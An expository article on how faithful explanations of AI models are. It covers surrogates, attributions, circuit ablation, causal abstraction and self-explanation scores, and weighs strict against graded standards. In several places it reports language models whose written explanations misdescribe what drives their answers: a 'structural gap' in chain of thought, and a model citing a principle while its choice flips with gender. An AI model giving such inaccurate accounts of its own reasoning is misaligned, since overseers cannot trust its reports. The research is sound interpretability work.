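# Graded, Local and Global Faithfulness of Explanations of AI Models

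## What an explanation of a model claims and how the claim is checked

An explanation of an AI model describes how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Their settings, often billions of numbers, are learned in training and not chosen by a programmer. Someone with access to a network can read every number and still not know why it rejected a loan application or produced one word instead of another. An explanation replaces the arithmetic with an account short enough to follow. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reaches its outputs. Short accounts leave things out, which raises the question of how much an explanation can get wrong and still count as faithful.

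The question matters most when people act on the explanation. A US lender that refuses credit has to send the applicant its "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use these notices as a case study in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They note that without a faithfulness requirement, a lender could give an innocuous reason for a refusal that was based on a protected characteristic. They also argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so nobody can assess it until there is a definite claim to check.

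### A loan model with a known rule

Suppose a lender uses a model whose workings nobody disputes. It approves an application if income is high and debt is low, or if the applicant has a guarantor (someone who agrees to repay if the borrower doesn't). It refuses all other applicants. The lender has 1,000 applicants. The last column of the table gives the decisions of a much simpler rule, "approve if income is high".

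| Applicants | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Loan model | "Approve if income is high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | high | low | no | approves | approves |
| 40 | high | high | no | refuses | approves |
| 360 | low | low for 180, high for 180 | no | refuses | refuses |
| 40 | low | low | yes | approves | refuses |

A model's input distribution is the set of inputs it may receive, together with the probability of each. Here, an applicant drawn at random has a 56% chance of coming from the first row and a 4% chance of having a guarantor. Three yes-or-no facts allow eight combinations, but three of them never occur because no applicant in this population who has a guarantor has a high income or high debt.

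### What each kind of explanation claims

The simpler rule is a surrogate, a model that someone builds to imitate a more complicated one. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list decision trees, rules and linear models as the usual choices, because people find them easy to understand. A surrogate may be global, meant to hold across all the inputs of a task, or local, covering one input or a small region around it. Either way the claim is that the model behaves as the surrogate does, and the check is to give both the same inputs and compare. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write the general form as an average loss:

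(1/N) Σ L(f(x), E(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output on input x, E(x) is the surrogate's output, N is the number of inputs and L is a penalty for disagreement. The surrogate "Approve if income is high" agrees with the loan model on the first and third rows, which cover 920 of the 1,000 applicants. With a penalty of 1 per mismatch, its average loss is 0.08. A lender who compared only approval rates would miss these 80 mismatches, because the model and the surrogate each approve 600 people. The surrogate approves 40 applicants whom the model refuses and refuses 40 whom the model approves.

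A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to one output. For text, it is often a heat-map that highlights the important words. An attribution makes no predictions by itself, as Subhash and colleagues point out, so researchers test it by changing the input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat-maps as claims about which parts of the input are more relevant than others. The usual test is erasure, in which researchers remove the parts with the highest scores and see whether the decision changes.

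But "income mattered" can mean more than one thing. Take an applicant from the first row, and suppose the attribution picks out income alone. Removing a feature means replacing it with some reference value; let the reference be low income, high debt and no guarantor. Shanklin and colleagues set out two standard scores:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the chosen features)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the chosen features)

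The function s is the model's score for its original decision, in this case 1 if it approves and 0 if it refuses. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score. Remove income and the model refuses, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible. Keep only income and the model refuses again, because debt has gone back to high, so the sufficiency score is 1, the worst possible. Income is a correct answer to the question of what this approval depended on, and an incorrect answer to the question of what was enough to produce it. Naming income and debt together passes both tests. (The pair is also a sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees the output whatever the other features are.)

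A circuit is a claim that a certain subset of a network's components performs a particular task. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and sentences like "Anna and Paul sat down, and Paul handed the keys to", where the right continuation is "Anna". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-built circuit for this task that contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

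Language models can also explain themselves in writing, through a rationale or the step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) that comes before an answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts these, like highlighted words, as simplified and possibly imprecise approximations of the model's internal workings. Free text can assert nearly anything, so it is harder to determine what a written explanation claims about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. The test shows an observer the model's answer to a question and compares how well the observer predicts its response to a slightly altered question with and without the explanation.

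Suppose the loan model could generate written explanations, and its explanation for refusing an applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor gave debt as the reason. An observer would expect the same person with low debt to get the loan, but the model would still refuse. In its review of earlier chain-of-thought experiments, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a "structural gap" between models' stated reasoning and the factors that drive their outputs.

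### The same outputs and the same workings

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predicted outputs match the model's. It is one measurable part of faithfulness, and it is convenient because measuring it only requires running both and comparing the results. But two systems can produce the same outputs by different procedures. The rule "approve if debt is low and the applicant has either a high income or a guarantor" agrees with the loan model on all 1,000 applicants, but it wrongly makes debt matter for people with a guarantor. The two would disagree on any applicant with high debt and a guarantor. A table of the model's decisions for all eight combinations of income, debt and guarantor would always agree with the model, but it would not describe the model's procedure, which looks at income and debt together and then at the guarantor.

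Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this distinction with the terms behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness, which amounts to fidelity, requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the network. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match those the network computes, over some distribution of data. Usage elsewhere is loose. Subhash and colleagues treat "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms, and people who study circuits routinely use "faithfulness" for scores that compare only outputs.

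Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. An entirely convincing explanation can still misdescribe how the model reached its prediction, and they suggest that this may be the worst case.

### Ablation and KL divergence

Testing a circuit requires interfering with the network, mainly through ablation, which means replacing the activity of chosen components and seeing what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the version that takes the replacement activity from another input. For example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activity. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activity with the saved values. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. To test a whole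 circuit, researchers instead ablate everything outside it and check that the output is preserved.

The replacement can also be zeros, or the component's average over a set of inputs. Zeros can push the network into states far from normal. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that averages and values from another input disrupt the network less because they delete only the information that varies across the inputs in use and preserve whatever is constant. A circuit that passes a test with either of these replacements may therefore depend on background processing not listed as part of it.

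The loan model could be a network with one component for "high income and low debt" and another for the guarantor. Zeroing the guarantor component turns 40 approvals into refusals and leaves the other 960 decisions unchanged. But an applicant with a high income, low debt and a guarantor would qualify by either route, so removing one component at a time would not change the decision and would suggest that neither component mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this arrangement, called an OR gate, and real networks contain something similar. When researchers ablate certain important heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, backup heads take over their function.

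To turn a circuit test into a number, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides what the circuit achieves by what the full model achieves:

E[m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] / E[m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

M is the model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, ∅ is the model with every component ablated, and E is the average over inputs. m is a measure of success at the task, such as the margin by which the network scores "Anna" above "Paul". A perfect circuit scores 1, but a circuit can also score 1 if its m is too high on some inputs and too low on others, because the errors cancel in the average. The score can also exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues report 1.486 for the circuits that one automated method found in GPT-2 small, which means that the circuits' average margin for the right name was larger than the model's.

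KL divergence avoids the cancelling. It compares two whole probability distributions, and on any given input a difference in either direction raises it:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

If P(y) is the model's probability for output y and Q(y) is the circuit's, the KL divergence is the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when the outputs follow P. It is zero when the two are identical. If the model gives "Anna" 90% and "Paul" 10%, while the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.5) + 0.1 · log(0.25), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. Both would answer "Anna", so counting matching answers would show perfect agreement. Because raw divergences are hard to interpret, *MechRL* (2026) rescales them so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score of a circuit with every connection cut.

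Somebody still has to set the tolerance, which is the amount of disagreement that is acceptable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful if it keeps the full model's performance across a task to within the tolerance. Two different circuits can both qualify, so passing the test does not make a circuit the only candidate for the mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in five language models of the Pythia family, which dates from 2023. The study extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task while varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but those extracted with rare words largely worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

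### 92% faithful, or unfaithful?

The surrogate rule "approve if income is high" predicts the loan model's decisions rather well, but it leaves out two of the three facts the model uses and is wrong about every applicant with a guarantor. If faithfulness is a matter of degree, we could call the rule 92% faithful, using its fidelity as the measure. If faithfulness is instead a standard that an explanation either meets or fails, we could call the rule unfaithful because it wrongly implies that the model decides by income alone.

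The second choice is which inputs to score the explanation on, because its errors are not scattered at random. The surrogate is right about everyone in two rows of the table and wrong about everyone in the other two. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network when they scored circuits for the name-completion task separately on the prompts that GPT-2 small got right and the prompts it got wrong. With averages as the replacement values, the circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers and only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. In one of their test sets the model erred on just 225 of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could miss most of those errors with little effect on its average score. Such a circuit may be good enough for someone who wants to know how the model usually completes these sentences, but it would be little help to someone trying to find out why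 the model fails.

The lender likewise has to choose whether to judge the surrogate on each applicant, on average, or on the applicants for whom it fails to match the model. For any one person, the surrogate either agrees with the model or doesn't. It agrees for 92% of the whole population, but for none of the 40 people with a guarantor.

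## The strict view that an explanation wrong anywhere is unfaithful

On the strict view, "approve if income is high" is an unfaithful explanation of the loan model, despite its 92% fidelity. The best-known argument for this view is in Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a black box (a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow) on 90% of cases. Its explanations are then wrong in the other 10%. A user who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust any of them, and so can't trust the black box either. Rudin also holds that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, but the 90% argument requires only that some explanations are wrong and that nobody can tell which.

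Users can pick out only some of the bad explanations. A loan officer who has both the model's decision and the surrogate's can see the 80 mismatches, but the matches are harder to judge. The loan model refuses 180 applicants with low income, high debt and no guarantor. The surrogate refuses them too, but gives low income as the reason. An applicant who believed this and found a better-paid job would still be refused because of the debt, and the officer could not have predicted this from the two outputs. So the share of bad explanations can be larger than the share of mismatched outputs.

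The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) restates the argument and adds that surrogates tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundary, where a small change to the input would change the decision. People also most need an explanation in these borderline cases.

The argument is weakest where it moves from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box. A wrong explanation doesn't make a good model worse; it only leaves the user without a reason to trust the model. That matters more in some settings, and Rudin aims the argument mainly at high-stakes decisions and at people looking for faults in a model.

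### Right outputs, wrong reasons

Rudin's second objection applies even to surrogates that get nearly every output right. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison use age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race. But race correlates with both, so a surrogate could predict such a model's outputs fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." A judge or defendant who read this would wrongly believe that the model explicitly uses race.

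Rudin thinks a real dispute went wrong in this way. The news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, of depending on race. Its evidence was that a linear model it had built to approximate COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

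She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which changes the claim being made. "The model approves 93% of high-income applicants and refuses 90% of low-income ones" is true of the loan model, so even the strictest critic could accept it as a summary, but it doesn't tell any applicant why the model refused them.

A surrogate can also hide a feature that the model does use. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how this affects people's trust. They showed 47 law students the 37 features in a set of US bail records and asked which ones a model should use to decide who is too risky to release. All the students opposed using race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored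 the two wanted features. They wrote it as readable if-then rules so they could show some participants the model itself and others only a surrogate.

In the main study, 41 of the students each saw one of four descriptions and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. All had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

| What the participant saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
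|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the two wanted features, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The surrogate that revealed the use of race and the one that hid it best differ by 0.7 percentage points in fidelity and by 78 in trust. The trust figures are rough because each group had only about ten people, but the gap is very large. The other six students could ask for further explanations, such as one broken down by race, and only one of them trusted the model.

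Lakkaraju and Bastani prove with a small example that even perfect fidelity wouldn't have helped. Suppose people want the model to use feature x₁ but not x₂, and the two are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0. A surrogate that outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0 agrees with the model on every input that occurs, but it uses the wrong feature. A strict standard based only on outputs would accept this surrogate, so the standard also has to cover the reasons for the model's outputs.

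### Models that serve as their own explanation

Rudin proposes using a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, so that no surrogate is needed. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. In her example, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

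*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) did find a small loss from explaining a black box instead of using a readable model. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917, and a readable additive model reached 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) A predictor built from explanations of the black box by SHAP, a popular tool that scores how much each feature contributed to an output, reached 0.895. On these numbers, the explanations showed almost as much as the readable model would have. But the paper concedes that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons, which was Rudin's original complaint.

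Jacovi and Goldberg have a different worry about the remedy. They point out that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be tested. Some researchers used to make this claim about attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some words more weight than others, because the weights seemed to show which words mattered. Several studies in 2019 cast doubt on it. The worry applies much less to a three-rule model, because anyone can apply the rules by hand and check the result.

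Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) restate the strict standard in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. They argue that the law requires "completely faithful" explanations of high-stakes decisions, which reveal the reasoning that the model actually used. Their formal definition is more permissive than this sounds. It covers models made of rules, which refuse an applicant who meets all the conditions of any one rule. An explanation e is faithful if it includes every condition of some rule f_r that the applicant meets (f_r ⊆ e).

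The explanation can leave out other rules that the applicant also meets, as long as a notice warns that there may be other reasons. It can also add conditions. If the rule is "income under 5,000", "income under 5,000 and age 20 or under" counts as completely faithful, since the model refuses everyone who fits it. Zhong and colleagues add conditions deliberately, because narrower explanations make the model harder for a competitor to copy. They defend this by noting that the lender could have split the rule into two, one for each age group, without changing any decision. But an applicant who reads the longer version will probably conclude, wrongly, that age counted against them.

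US lending rules set a different standard. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation requires lenders with credit scoring systems to name only factors that the system scored, and to include every factor that was a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor hurt the application. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the rule and the official interpretation still apply.

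A ban on false statements also doesn't stop true ones from misleading people. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people the predictions of a model that expects every Black man to fail the bar exam and everyone else to pass. All the information shown was correct. One group saw only basic facts about where the model came from, the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The third group went along with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. No participant fully worked out what the model based its predictions on.

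*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports user studies of five explanation tools, including SHAP, on biased models. The better people understood an explanation, the more bias they noticed and the less they trusted the model. This is evidence against the idea that nobody can rely on approximate explanations for anything.

### Refutation by counterexample

If any error makes an explanation unfaithful, a single bad explanation shows that a method isn't always faithful. Many papers have refuted explanation methods this way. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these refutations, each of which makes it easy to show that a method is unfaithful and nearly impossible to show that it is faithful.

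The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that a surrogate is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's, and that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with the same decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the idea in 2019 by training models to copy another model's predictions while producing different attention weights. To confirm that a method is faithful, someone would have to test it on every possible model that makes the same decisions. The assumption is also doubtful, because a faithful method should explain the loan model and a lookup table of its decisions differently, and it would fail the test for doing so.

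The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers can refute an explanation method by changing the input slightly, for example by adding the same constant to every input, and finding that the explanation changes although the decision doesn't. To confirm a method, they would have to check a huge number of inputs, perhaps all of them. The test is also awkward for text, because a word can't be changed by a very small amount.

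Heat-maps rest on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A heat-map can be refuted by erasure, which means deleting the parts it highlights and finding that the model's output doesn't change. But if a loan applicant has a guarantor and also qualifies on income and debt, deleting the guarantor leaves the approval unchanged. A heat-map that highlights the guarantor would then fail the test, even though the guarantor was enough for approval. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because it covers only the inputs and deletions that someone tried.

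Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) also use counterexamples to defend the strict view in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They argue that explanations without guarantees can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions, and they mainly criticize SHAP. In one of their examples, a model has two features, each either 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1.

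Now explain the output when both features are 1. Feature 1 settles the matter, because once it is 1 the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. SHAP's scores are based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the players in a game. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, records how the model's expected output changes, and averages over the possible orders:

- Before either feature is known, the expected output is 0.75.
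- If feature 1 comes first, the expected output rises by 0.25 to 1, and feature 2 then adds nothing.
- If feature 2 comes first, the expected output rises by 0.5 to 1.25, and feature 1 then lowers it by 0.25 to 1.

Feature 1 scores (0.25 − 0.25)/2 = 0 and feature 2 scores (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Feature 1 guaranteed the output but gets no credit, while feature 2 gets all of it despite making no difference. Létoffé and colleagues write that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" in response to the argument that SHAP has tens of thousands of citations and a record of useful results.

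A better defence of SHAP draws on Shanklin and colleagues, who argue that the general requirement of faithfulness does not specify what an explanation means, so two reasonable tests can disagree about the same explanation. SHAP's scores correctly divide up the difference between the average output, 0.75, and the actual output, 1. They are misleading if a zero means that the feature was irrelevant, which is how Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading". The counterexample is still a good warning against reading the scores as a list of the features that mattered.

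Their replacement gives a set of features the value 1 if it is a sufficient reason for the output and 0 if it isn't. In the example, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. The exact check takes too long for complex models, so their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores and tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. They compared its ranking of the most important features with SHAP's on eleven datasets and found essentially no correlation, they concluded. That conclusion is too strong, since the average overlap (where 1 is a perfect match) ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers.

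Jacovi and Goldberg think the practice of refutation is unproductive. They expect every method to fail sooner or later, because an explanation is an approximation, and they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". A lender may be able to avoid the problem by switching to a model with three rules, but someone who has to explain a large language model can't. A standard that every explanation fails doesn't help that person choose between explanations. It rejects both "approve if income is high", which matches the loan model on 920 applicants, and "approve if income is low", which matches it on 80.

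## The graded view that faithfulness is a matter of degree

Someone choosing between those two rules needs to know how faithful each one is. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to place explanations on a "grayscale" of faithfulness instead of judging them simply faithful or unfaithful. They challenge the field to define faithfulness so that people can say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice".

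They expect the degree to vary between models and tasks. A method might give more faithful explanations of a model that rates movie reviews than of one that answers questions. They also expect it to vary within a single model, between neighborhoods of similar inputs or even between single inputs. People could still use a method that fails in some cases, as long as they can say with some confidence where it works. Rudin's 90% argument would then not apply, because it assumes that users can't tell the good explanations from the bad.

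An explanation can be useful to people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights shows what the model relied on. So the intended use can determine how much faithfulness is enough, but measuring faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition to others.

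### Three choices that fix a degree

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer such a definition. They treat the network and the explanation as causal models, which are sets of variables that affect one another and that an experimenter can intervene on. The network is the low-level model, with a variable for every neuron, and the explanation is the high-level model, with only a few variables, such as "has a guarantor". One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the explanation, and another, ω, does the same for interventions.

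The explanation is an exact abstraction if the two always stay in step. Change something in the network and translate the result, or make the matching change in the explanation, and the answer has to be the same. A single mismatch breaks the relation. Geiger and colleagues wanted something more useful in practice, so they also define an approximate version:

S[ Sim( τ(network after I), explanation after ω(I) ) ], with I drawn from P

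Here I is an intervention, and the evaluator chooses Sim, P and S. Sim measures how similar the translated state of the network is to the state of the explanation. It might be 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, or the distance between two numbers. P is a probability distribution over interventions that determines how much each test counts. S is the statistic that combines all the comparisons into one number, usually the average.

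In their example, the model adds two whole numbers, and the explanation rounds both down to a multiple of ten before adding them. For 17 and 25, the model gets 42, which translates to 40, while the explanation gets 10 + 20 = 30. The explanation is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. Otherwise it is right. If Sim is the distance, P makes all pairs equally likely and S is the average, the result is 4.5.

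Other choices give the same explanation very different scores. If Sim only records whether the answers match, the average is 55%. If Sim is the distance and S is the maximum, as in an earlier version of the theory by Beckers and colleagues, the result is 10. If P includes only numbers that end in 0 to 4, the error is always 0. A degree of faithfulness therefore means little unless the evaluator states all three choices. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave them open because they think the right measure depends on the situation.

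### Interchange intervention accuracy

The best-known score of this kind relies on interchange interventions, another name for patching with activity from a second input. The experimenter copies one component's activity from a source input into the run on a base input and makes the matching swap in the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output:

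IIA = E[ 1 if the two outputs match after swap I, otherwise 0 ], with I drawn from P

Suppose the loan model is again a two-component network, and the experimenter tests the rule "approve if debt is low and the applicant has either a high income or a guarantor", which matches all the lender's decisions but misuses debt. The guarantor component corresponds to the rule's guarantor condition, so the experimenter makes the swaps in both.

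Take four applicants and let each serve as base and as source, which makes 16 swaps. In 12 of them the source has no guarantor, and the network and the rule agree every time. In the other four, the swap gives the base applicant a guarantor:

| Base applicant | Network after the swap | Rule after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | approves | approves |
| High income, high debt | approves | refuses |
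| Low income, high debt | approves | refuses |
| Low income, low debt, already has a guarantor | approves | approves |

The outputs match in 14 of 16 swaps, so the IIA is 87.5%, even though the rule's fidelity on the same four applicants is 100%. Some swaps combine high debt with a guarantor, which never occurs among the lender's applicants, and these swaps reveal the rule's mistake. The loan model's actual rule would have an IIA of 100%.

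The score again depends on P. If the experimenter draws base and source at random from the 1,000 applicants, only 4% of sources have a guarantor and 22% of bases have high debt. The mismatches then make up 0.88% of swaps, so the IIA is 99.1%. If the experimenter always uses a source with a guarantor, the IIA is 78%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats scores under different choices of P as different claims about the explanation. Swapping each variable with a probability of 0.1 tests whether the explanation holds under mild interference, and raising the probability to 0.5 makes the test much more severe.

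Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to show what a perfect score looks like. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. According to the explanation, the network compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. There are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 ways to combine a base with a source, so they could check every swap. The network and the explanation always agreed.

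When the network instead learns the task from examples, its weights don't reveal the algorithm, and the explanation fits only after a learned rotation has mixed the neurons into new variables. Researchers then need to report this translation from neurons to variables as well. Under the definition in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), an algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network if a suitable translation exists. An experimenter who tries many translations and keeps the best may get a high score partly because of the search.

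### Where an explanation holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that an explanation is slightly off everywhere, or that it is right in one region and wrong in another. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to distinguish these cases. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions turn out as the explanation predicts, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.

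Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small, after training it on a logic puzzle with the same form as the loan rule, (A and B) or C. One location in the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, one where "A and B" was always false, so the answer was C, and one where "A and B" was always true. The location held C, not the final answer. A component that tracks only the guarantor would likewise seem to hold the lender's decision if the experimenter tested it only on applicants who don't qualify by income and debt. Li and colleagues used the split to correct the explanation, which they couldn't have done from the 78% score alone.

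Their next test used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024. The model read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, but the explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last, and badly for the other six. On new prompts about those four positions, the IIA was 90%. Choosing the prompts with a classifier that used the model's internal features raised it to 98%. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, since a user can tell in advance whether the explanation applies.

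A high score in a region can also be too easy to get. Li and colleagues examined a part of Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within both a group of mostly English-speaking cities and a Spanish-speaking group. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another shouldn't change the answer, so an explanation can hardly fail there. Li and colleagues rightly count this result as a failure. A high score within a region means very little unless the swaps there can change the answer.

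### How much self-explanations help an observer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) grades the explanations that language models write for their own answers. It covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all released in 2025. The models answered two-option questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, and whom to save in a trolley problem.

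For each question, the researchers found a similar one in the same dataset. In six of the datasets it differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five language models then acted as the observers, with and without the explanation, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

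This is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations remove. It is 1 if the explanations make the observers' predictions perfect, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make the predictions worse. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All observers wrong |
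|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model scored above zero. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest at 36.5%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

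The scores varied even more between tasks, as Jacovi and Goldberg had predicted. The average was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the trolley problems. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the trolley problems, where the observers would have done better by ignoring its explanations. GPT-5.2 also had trouble with the trolley problems. In one case, it let four men die instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the genders.

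NSG is better evidence of an explanation's predictive value than of whether a model has correctly described how it reached its answer. An NSG of 35% doesn't mean that 35% of an explanation is true. The researchers also gave the observers explanations by models from other families that had chosen the same answer, and these scored nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the outsiders' 31.7%. Across the five families, the models' own explanations scored higher by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the study takes as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent, but explanations by outsiders that had never seen the model's workings still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the score.

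The score also depends on the observers. The three weaker observers gained 11 to 12 percentage points from the explanations and the two stronger ones about 5, partly because the weaker ones had more errors to correct. Some models also can't reach 100%, because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen 3 32B's explanations scored 35.6%, but an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%.

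### A tolerance turns a degree into a verdict

The main objection to the graded view is that, without a threshold, it permits any explanation. A lender could call "approve if income is low" 8% faithful and send it to applicants. Requiring explanations to be "sufficiently faithful" prevents this only if someone decides how faithful is sufficient.

Geiger and colleagues allow for this by adding a cutoff, η. An explanation whose score passes the cutoff is an η-approximate abstraction of the model. We can then read a yes-or-no verdict as a degree of faithfulness plus a tolerance for error. The rule that misuses debt had an IIA of 99.1% on random swaps, so it passes with a tolerance of 5% and fails with a tolerance of zero. The strict view fits the same scheme, with the tolerance set at zero and each explanation judged by its worst error. The strict and graded views therefore disagree more about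 how to score errors and how much error to tolerate than about what faithfulness is.

Setting a tolerance for mismatched outputs doesn't help if the similarity measure misses the important errors. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, any sensible tolerance would accept both the surrogate that revealed the use of race and the one that hid it best. A critic who cares about race needs a measure that also compares the reasons for the outputs.

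Asiaee shows how to decide from a limited number of tests whether an explanation is faithful enough. The evaluator declares the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the score, and then picks a minimum fidelity. The explanation passes once the lower confidence bound on its fidelity reaches that minimum. The simplest formula in the paper requires 738 tests to estimate fidelity to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 18,445 to estimate it to within 1 point. This formula assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance. Asiaee provides other bounds for evaluators who check the results as they come in and stop when the results look good. The evaluator still has to justify the minimum, because the tests can only show that an explanation meets it.

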